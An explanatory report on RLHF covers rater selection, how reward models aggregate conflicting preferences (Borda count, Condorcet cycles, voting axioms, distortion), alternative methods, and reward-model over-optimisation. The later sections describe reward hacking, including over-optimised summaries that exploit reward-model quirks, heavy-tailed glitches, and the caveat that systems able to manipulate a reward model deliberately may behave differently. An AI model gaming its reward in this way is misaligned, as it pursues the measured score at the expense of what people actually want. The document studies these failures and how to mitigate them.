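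If expert raters charge ten times as much as ordinary raters, the same budget buys a tenth of the hours, which makes random error about three times as large. Experts can still be worth the price. If 60% of ordinary raters prefer a confident but wrong answer about tax law, hiring more of them won't help, while a handful of tax lawyers would probably get it right. But the lawyers may be poor judges of whether someone with little schooling could follow the answer. They also have higher incomes and more education than most users.

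For accuracy and some kinds of safety, there is a strong case for a trained panel over a representative one, which would reproduce common misconceptions along with common tastes. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could communicate closely with full-time contractors, and screened for people good at spotting sensitive content. Kirk and colleagues favour wider participation but accept that people's preferences can be bad for them, as when someone wants a chatbot to seem human despite evidence of harm.

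The case for expert raters is weaker where safety depends on values. Experts can say whether a dose is dangerous, but men and women disagreed about how toxic the same answers were, and no qualification would make either group right. Trained raters also follow instructions that somebody else wrote. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when rating training data, then to reverse that order for the final evaluation. The researchers recognised that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

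### Asking the public about the rules

If instructions matter this much, the public could help write them without rating any outputs. OpenAI has tried this with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and guides their training. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* has since described collective alignment as a continuing way to gather public feedback.

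A change to the rules can affect far more training data than 1,000 people could rate. But the company still decides which changes to adopt, and a survey of this size provides little information about small groups. A group that makes up 2% of respondents would have about 20 members, and if they split evenly on a rule, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way.

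## Combining ratings that disagree

Even with careful raters who match the users perfectly, a developer still has to turn their conflicting choices into one score per output. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model was not most people's first choice. Developers rarely decide explicitly how to weigh the people who liked such a model against those who preferred something else. They usually fit one Bradley–Terry score per output to the pooled comparisons. This treats raters as if they all had the same tastes and differed only by random error, but when they sincerely disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote.

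### The voting rule inside the reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to such data ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by how often raters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

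The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out in their survey. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to it. That happens only if, for every output y, the average win rate the model predicts equals the real one:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over rivals z = average share of raters who prefer y to z

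The left side rises with r(y), so outputs with higher win rates get higher scores. The result assumes unlimited ratings, equal sampling of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
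|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A wins a majority against each rival, but B has the highest average, so the best-fitting scores put B first, 0.53 points above A. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If the developer removes C from the data, A leads B by 0.20. Tuning then magnifies the difference. At β = 0.1, the exact solution of the standard objective multiplies the odds of B over A by about 200 with C in the data, and the odds of A over B by about 7 without it.

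B is a reasonable winner in some ways, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable answers, which its critics call bland. It is harder to defend letting C, which nobody ranks first, determine whether A or B wins. The winner also depends on how often each pair is sampled. A would come first if the developer collected more than 4.5 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each of the other pairs.

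C could be a slightly worse rewording of B. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in this kind of data, because a generator tends to produce the same few answers in different words. Their correction gives an answer less weight when it has close neighbours. Its guarantee holds only if preferences change gradually as answers change, but everyone prefers B to its near-copy, so the condition fails here. If B and C each got half of A's weight, B would still come first.

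### Strength of preference

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the rest, the information could determine whether they can afford to go.

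Suppose that mentioning the grant reduces the benefit of an answer by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%, who are low-income students. The average user gains 9.2 points. But 80% of users choose the answer that leaves the grant out, so the reward model puts that answer ahead by log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies its odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the low-income students stood to gain 5,000 points instead of 50, the comparisons and the tuned generator would be exactly the same.

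With two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so its quirks don't contribute to this. It also isn't obvious that a developer should always follow the strongest preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Axioms that a single score can break

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their preferences, tests voting rules against axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

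- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one output to another, the preferred output should score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should produce that ranking.

When each output can have any score, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the example above, the majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C on every pair, but the fitted scores rank the outputs B, A, C.

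Ge and colleagues proved that both axioms can fail if the reward model's scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features. The result applies, for example, when a reward model is built by freezing a language model and training only a new last layer. It is surprising that the first axiom can fail, because every standard voting rule satisfies it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one rater. Suppose a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of their detail and courtesy, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. The rater cares ten times as much about courtesy as about detail. One answer has a full unit more detail than a plain answer. Another has 0.01 units less detail and 0.01 units more courtesy than the plain answer, so the rater prefers it to the plain one. The model reduces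 its loss most by putting nearly all the weight on detail, because this widens the gap between the detailed answer's score and the other two. It then scores the courteous answer below the plain one, contradicting the only rater.

Disagreement among raters can keep score gaps from growing too large, as the limit on weights does. A large gap incurs a high loss whenever some raters preferred the lower-scored output, so the model can't make every gap arbitrarily large.

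More flexible reward models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that both axioms can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. For weighted sums, they showed that Pareto optimality holds in an idealised case where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and are spread evenly across all directions, though majority consistency can fail even in that case.

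All of these proofs use answers that the researchers placed by hand, so they show that failures can happen but not how often. Unanimity is also rare when there are many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. If it fails there, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could score higher.

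*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) provides some evidence from real ratings. It presents a method that penalises a weighted-sum reward model for each violation. On a dataset that records each rater's choices, the penalised model broke the axioms 16.12% less often than a Bradley–Terry model of the same form. So violations occur outside constructed examples, at least in simple reward models, and most of them remained despite the penalty.

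### Majorities that run in a circle

Sometimes no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the last third rank them Z, X, Y. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

A Bradley–Terry model does best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. Its average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the real splits, and more ratings would not close the gap.

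In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) showed that making a reward model more detailed can increase this kind of error. A reward model that cannot distinguish X from Z gives them the same score, which hides part of the cycle. Distinguishing them preserves more information about the answers but exposes a conflict that no set of scores can fit. In tests on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This error measures how well the scores fit people's choices, which may differ from how well a generator tuned on those scores would satisfy people.

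Cycles may be very common. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, even with three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. A cycle matters when it includes the best answers, but a cycle among mediocre answers does little harm if everyone agrees that another answer is better.

### How much satisfaction is at stake

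In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang worked out how much benefit users could lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any generator could provide to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of the possible benefit.

In the paper's model, each output gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1. Users choose between two outputs by the Bradley–Terry rule, where an output's score is its benefit to the user multiplied by a constant, η (β in the paper). The higher η is, the more reliably users choose the output that is better for them. At η = 5, a user who gets the full benefit from one output and none from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the benefits differ by only 0.2, the user picks the better one 73% of the time.

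When each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and 5.00 at η = 10. Unlimited ratings do not lower it.

The proof relies on populations that produce identical data. Suppose η = 5 and 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group almost always chooses A, but the second chooses against it only 62% of the time because its members barely care. These preferences cancel out, so every pair of answers splits evenly and A can't be identified from the comparisons. Yet A gives users an average benefit of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each other answer. With many answers, any method will probably miss A and deliver only about 40% of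 the benefit it could have.

RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, it can reach roughly η when η is large, but never exceeds the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 at η = 5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in η.

For example, suppose η = 10 and there are three possible answers. Nearly all users get a benefit of 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. One user in 1,000 gets 1 from B and nothing from the others. The average benefit of A is therefore about 100 times that of B. But A hardly ever beats C, and B beats C slightly more often because of that one user. If raters compare A and B with C more than about 1,100 times as often as with each other, B gets a higher score than A. This does no harm if the generator can produce C, which scores highest of all. But if the starting model almost never writes C, tuning can only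 move probability between A and B, and it moves probability from A to B.

Such a lopsided dataset is unlikely, but the example shows a real risk in collecting ratings on answers very different from the starting model's. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to what developers try to do. Distortion is also a worst-case measure, so these figures don't estimate what users of existing chatbots lose.

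### What anonymous ratings cannot reveal

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. They may all be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may strongly want one answer and half the other. If each rater makes one comparison, the data will look the same in both cases, however many raters there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm can always work out from comparisons alone which outputs have the higher average benefit.

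Showing each rater the same pair again can distinguish the two cases, because only people with strong views will choose consistently. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mixture of views if preferences depend on the answers' features in a fairly simple way. Asking each rater to pick the best of three answers is also enough under suitable conditions.

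Developers often already have several comparisons from the same person. Each InstructGPT ranking, for example, produced several, but the standard loss ignores that one person made them all. Storing a rater identifier with each comparison would take little effort, and without one the developer can't tell later which comparisons came from the same person.

### One rater per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite breaking many axioms, because developers usually pay only one rater to judge each pair. If each pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one rater, each answer wins either 0% or 100% of the time against each rival, so its average win rate depends only on how many rivals it beats. They proved that the reward model then satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies Condorcet consistency, which requires an answer that beats every rival by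 a majority to come first. Pareto optimality can still fail, because the labels may form a cycle.

The condition is realistic for some datasets. InstructGPT's rankings covered every pair of answers that the rater saw, and most had a single rater. But other datasets leave many pairs unlabelled, and Community Alignment has at least ten raters for some of its prompts. The proof also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts rated by different people, so its scores are probably pulled back towards averages over raters, and therefore towards the Borda count.

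A more basic problem is that the "majority" in this theorem is one person. In the earlier example, raters split 55% to 45% over answers A, B and C. If a rater is picked at random for each pair, A beats both rivals only 0.55², or 30%, of the time, even though most raters prefer it to each of them. B comes first 45% of the time, and in the remaining 25% the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. The theorem holds for the labels in each case.

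Xiao and colleagues call the result "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money, and recommend changing the method if developers collect more ratings per pair. They do not test whether the result explains RLHF's success. A simpler explanation is that raters agree about many pairs, and most voting rules give the same answer when raters agree.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

The main alternatives make different compromises.

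| Method | Optimises | Needs | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote labels | Number of rivals an output beats | Several raters per pair | Size of the majority |
| Nash learning | Win rate against the strongest rival generator | A model that compares two outputs | Strength of preference |
| Worst-off-group objective | Result for the group served worst | Group labels and comparable scores | Some average benefit |
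| Group-specific outputs | Benefit within each group | Group membership during use | One answer for everybody |
| Distributional reward model | Average score or a cautious estimate | Ordinary comparisons | Some disputed but useful outputs |
| Personalised reward model | Each user's predicted preference | Ratings from each user | Exposure to other views |
| Response times | Average benefit, estimated from speed | Accurate timing | Robustness to hurried raters |

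The smallest change is to use **majority-vote labels**. Xiao and colleagues replace all the ratings of a pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This ranks outputs by how many rivals they beat, which is Copeland's voting rule. In the example with three answers, A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. With free scores, the method satisfies all the axioms discussed here. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers already take majority votes, treating the minority's choices as noise.

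The method disadvantages minorities. In the Pell Grant example, it would turn an 80–20 split into 100–0, as if no user wanted to hear about the grant. It can also still violate Pareto optimality when the reward model is a weighted sum of features. Ge and colleagues designed a variant to prevent this. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the outputs that the reward model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. To use this variant, the developer has to know or estimate which answer the majority prefers in every pair.

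**Nash learning from human feedback** does not use scores. The developer trains a model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, then looks for a generator whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival generator. In practice, the generator trains against versions of itself. The resulting generator would always produce A in the first example, and would produce X, Y and Z a third of the time each in the Condorcet cycle. As with RLHF, developers add a KL penalty to keep the generator near the starting model.

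Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible for methods that use only anonymous comparisons, 2.53 at η = 5, and that a limit on drift doesn't increase it. This is a strong theoretical argument for Nash learning over RLHF. But like the other methods, Nash learning doesn't account for how strongly users prefer an answer. Without the KL penalty, it would always give the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, even if only 51% of users preferred that answer.

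**Worst-off-group objectives** are meant to protect minorities directly, by choosing the generator that gives the worst-served group the best result. That group is hard to identify because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so developers can't use them to tell whether low-income students are worse off than high-income ones. Some methods instead minimise the largest training loss of any group, but a group of careless raters will also have a large loss, and the developer would then be prioritising noise.

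Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present a method that gives different outputs to different groups. It measures each group's benefit against the best that any single mix of outputs could give that group, instead of comparing groups with each other. Users can belong to several groups at once. The guarantee for each group matches the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population, and it is much better if the group's members like the same things.

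One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 1.08 times as good as what the method provided, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. Coffee suits this approach well because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. The method also requires data on which groups a user belongs to, in training and in use, and a chatbot may not have access to a student's family income. Small groups need a lot of data. For the same guarantee, a group that makes up 2% of users needs about five times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

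**Distributional reward models** predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. In one version, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each output a mean μ and a spread s, and set the chance that raters prefer A to B to

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic function. A large spread pulls an output's win rates towards 50%. Another version, which they call categorical, predicts a probability for each of several score levels.

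They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which half of the comparisons ask which answer is more helpful and half ask which is less harmful. The reward model's input doesn't include which question the rater was answering, so the question is hidden context. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and recorded how often it rated the unsafe answer higher. They also measured how often its ratings matched people's judgments of which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

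| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, all data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, all data, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. This roughly halved the unsafe choices compared with the standard model, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. The version with a mean and a spread reduced them less, to 20.3%. Both versions detected the hidden context. In the categorical version, for example, the answers explained 41% of the variation in predicted scores on the mixed data, compared with 63% and 53% on the two halves separately. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not use them to tune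 a chatbot.

A wide range of scores does not show why raters disagree, so the model may treat an answer that confuses raters the same way as one that divides them. Cautiously judging answers by their lowest ratings can also hurt the minority it seems meant to protect. For example, an answer that mentions the Pell Grant is good for some users but mildly annoying for most, and this method would penalize it.

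**Personalised reward models** predict each user's own preferences. Few users supply enough ratings to train a separate model, so according to Halpern and colleagues, these methods usually learn a small set of shared components and estimate how much weight each user gives them. In the first example, 55% of users would get A and the other 45% would get B, so everyone would get their first choice and the developer would not have to decide whose preference to follow. But Halpern and colleagues also report concerns that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also does not help with outputs that many people share, such as a public notice, or with requests that could harm somebody else.

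**Response times** could supply the missing information about how strongly raters prefer one answer. People tend to decide quickly when they like one answer much more than the other, and Halpern and colleagues list response time among the signals that developers could record without extra effort from the rater. In the example with identical data, the 20% of users who love A would presumably choose it quickly, while the other 80% would hesitate. But response time also depends on the length of the answers, the rater's reading speed and whether the rater is reading at all. A rater who is paid per task and quickly clicks at random would appear to have very strong preferences.

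## Over-optimisation toward predicted preferences

No matter how a developer combines the ratings, the reward model only predicts what people would prefer. The fifth assumption is that raising the predicted score also raises real preference. This usually holds early in training. Over-optimisation begins later, when the predicted score keeps rising but real preference levels off or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

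Two other faults can look like over-optimisation. An undertrained generator also disappoints people, but its predicted score and real preference are both still rising, so more training helps. A reward that is wrong from the start does harm from the first update. If raters consistently choose confident answers over correct ones, even light training makes answers more confident and less correct, and stopping early only limits the damage. With over-optimisation, the developer has trained past the best stopping point. The predicted score rises in all three cases, so developers need to measure real preference at several points during training to tell them apart.

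*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider problem of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score at the expense of the intended goal. AI judges and automatic checks are vulnerable too. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented working.

### Choosing the best of 100

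Best-of-N shows the mechanism most simply. Suppose the reward model's score for an output is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning output scores about 3.5 on average. Its true quality averages only about 1.8, because choosing the highest score favours outputs that the reward model overrates as well as outputs that are good.

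*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, gives the general rule for normal errors. When the averages are zero,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In the example, the fraction is one half. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, it would be one tenth, and a winner with a score of 7.9 would have a quality of about 0.8. Normally distributed errors of this kind shrink the gain but never reverse it. When the fraction is one half, choosing from 10,000 outputs instead of 100 would raise the quality from 1.8 to 2.7. A developer who trusted the score would expect twice the real improvement, but would still be right to keep optimising.

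### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a glitch that adds anywhere from a hundred to a million points to its score, regardless of its quality. If any candidates contain glitches, the one with the largest glitch wins, and its quality is no better than average. The table shows the winner's average quality with and without glitches. In the last column, glitches occur only in garbled outputs with a quality of −3.

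| Outputs to choose from | Normal errors only | Glitches unrelated to quality | Glitches in garbled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

Reward model errors that are unrelated to quality can erase the gain from optimisation, but they can't push quality below its starting level. Quality can fall below that level only if the outputs that the reward model overrates most are also worse than average.

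The middle case resembles a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors. For any heavy-tailed reward, some generator achieves an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

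As an example of their construction, suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The starting model then produces an error above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. A tuned model that does so once in 1,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by more than 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.02, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.002 points. Average quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of outputs come from the same distribution as before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

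This proves that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. Reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also proved that quality grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and that quality has a light-tailed distribution with no upper limit.

The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot were close to normally distributed. It was less clear whether its scores on random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. A search for strings with extreme scores found one that scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chatbot would almost never write it. Making the chatbot produce that string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part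 of the possible text, but heavy tails don't look like the main problem in these models.

Kwa and colleagues think real declines happen because error depends on quality. Even a mild form of dependence can cancel the gain. In one example, the reward model judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores all go to middling outputs, so extreme selection returns average quality to where it started. If the errors favour bad outputs, quality ends up below its starting point.

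For example, if longer answers were better throughout the range that raters saw, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores at any length. Training then produces answers far longer than those the raters saw, and the extra length makes them worse but still raises their scores. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and consider it the main cause of the declines they measured.

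### A test with human raters

To test for over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to tune a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying β so that some stayed near the starting model and others moved far from it. Human raters compared the results with the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light tuning improved the summaries. Heavier tuning made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

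The most heavily tuned summaries are strangely worded. One user's own summary gave their age, sex and city and said they wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised version began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent had almost the same structure, with "stubbornly" near the start and "pls halp" at the end. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post, so the reward model was still rewarding content to some extent, but it also rewarded phrases that no sensible reader would want.

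The pleas for help may have come from patterns in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues gave another reward model of the same size pairs of summaries that were identical except that one ended with "What should I do?". The model scored that version higher about 66% of the time, although the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. Many posts elsewhere on Reddit do ask for advice, so the phrase was probably a useful sign of a good summary in most of the training data.

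ROUGE is an automatic measure that scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a human-written one. When the researchers used best-of-N with up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they chose by ROUGE than when they chose by the reward model. The reward model was therefore still the better target, as long as the developer stopped optimising in time.

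### Mapping the curve with a gold reward

Finding the peak precisely takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward, a stronger evaluator that stands in for real preference, in this case InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the researchers used most of these labels to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each of these smaller models and measured the results with the gold reward.

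The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for coefficients fitted to each reward model, the improvement followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a measures how quickly optimisation improves the output at first, and b measures how strongly the improvement fades. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

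The gain from best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 outputs per prompt. It would fall to zero at a KL divergence of 25, which corresponds to about 200 billion outputs per prompt. With coefficients like these, best-of-N would need too much computation to do much harm.

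Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.72 times that distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run would reach zero in less than three times as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly changed with reward model size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Making four passes over the same data didn't help as using four times as much data did.

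Gao and colleagues found that a larger generator was no more prone to over-optimisation. When they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold reward was similar. The larger generator gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. Both generators were far too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

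### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO produces the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of data. The researchers tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

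As the models moved further from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The reinforcement-learning curve above fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the good fit isn't strong evidence for that exact formula.

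Preference training can move probability to answers nobody rated because the comparisons don't determine how much total probability the rated answers should get. Suppose a prompt has three answers that are equally likely under the starting model, and the data contain two conflicting comparisons: one rater preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the two rated answers are equally likely, whether the generator gives each of them 50% or gives each 1% and the unrated third answer 98%. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to unrated outputs.

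The developer may not be able to detect over-optimisation from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of comparisons that a model ranked correctly was clearly related to its win rate. Penalising length didn't solve the problem and may have made the decline steeper.

### What more comparisons buy

More ratings give the reward model a more accurate picture of preference, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

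√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting model that the developer allows.

Each limit has a simple explanation if quality is normally distributed. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2, so a divergence capped at K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. The best of 2M normal draws is no more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get within a constant factor of these limits, even when raters make random errors.

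Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8. This raises the achievable gain by a factor of √2, or about 41%, but only if the KL budget rises too. A further 41% increase would take a trillion comparisons. If the KL budget stayed at 6.9, extra ratings would add no improvement under this rule.

The 41% figure assumes that every rated answer is relevant to every prompt. If only 1% were, the first thousand comparisons would count as about ten and the million as about 10,000, and the gain would double. The curves Aouad and colleagues fitted to their data also include a constant, which changes the percentage.

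The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to compare answers to prompts from the chatbot-voting site Arena. They trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, so the figure for a million is an extrapolation. They then used each reward model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward its choices reached.

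For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. Plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to matter. √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. For the larger models, the square root of log M had a clearer advantage. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The evidence also covers only choosing among, or reweighting, the starting model's answers, because the researchers didn't train a generator.

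### Stopping sooner

The simplest remedy is to stop before the gold reward peaks, either by ending training early or by limiting KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two methods had the same effect. A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. The researchers suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

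A penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can also limit improvement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and colleagues, used a similar gold-reward design but gave 25% of the comparisons the wrong label to imitate disagreement between raters. With a single reward model, PPO needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, and the final gold reward was much lower than with a weaker penalty.

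Early stopping loses less if the developer can find the peak, but finding it requires new human ratings. If one version of the generator wins 60% of comparisons and a later one 57%, each needs roughly 2,000 ratings before the difference exceeds two standard errors. The DPO results suggest checking several times within a single pass through the data.

Limiting the reward would stop a single glitch from dominating, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case they describe. But a bound can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, an automated stock trader with a bounded reward would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

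### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. If each makes its own mistakes, an output that fools one of them probably won't fool the rest. The developer can average the scores, or score pessimistically by taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Here is how five reward models might score two answers:

| | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
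|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Answer B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

One outlier is enough for A to win on the average, but B wins under both pessimistic rules.

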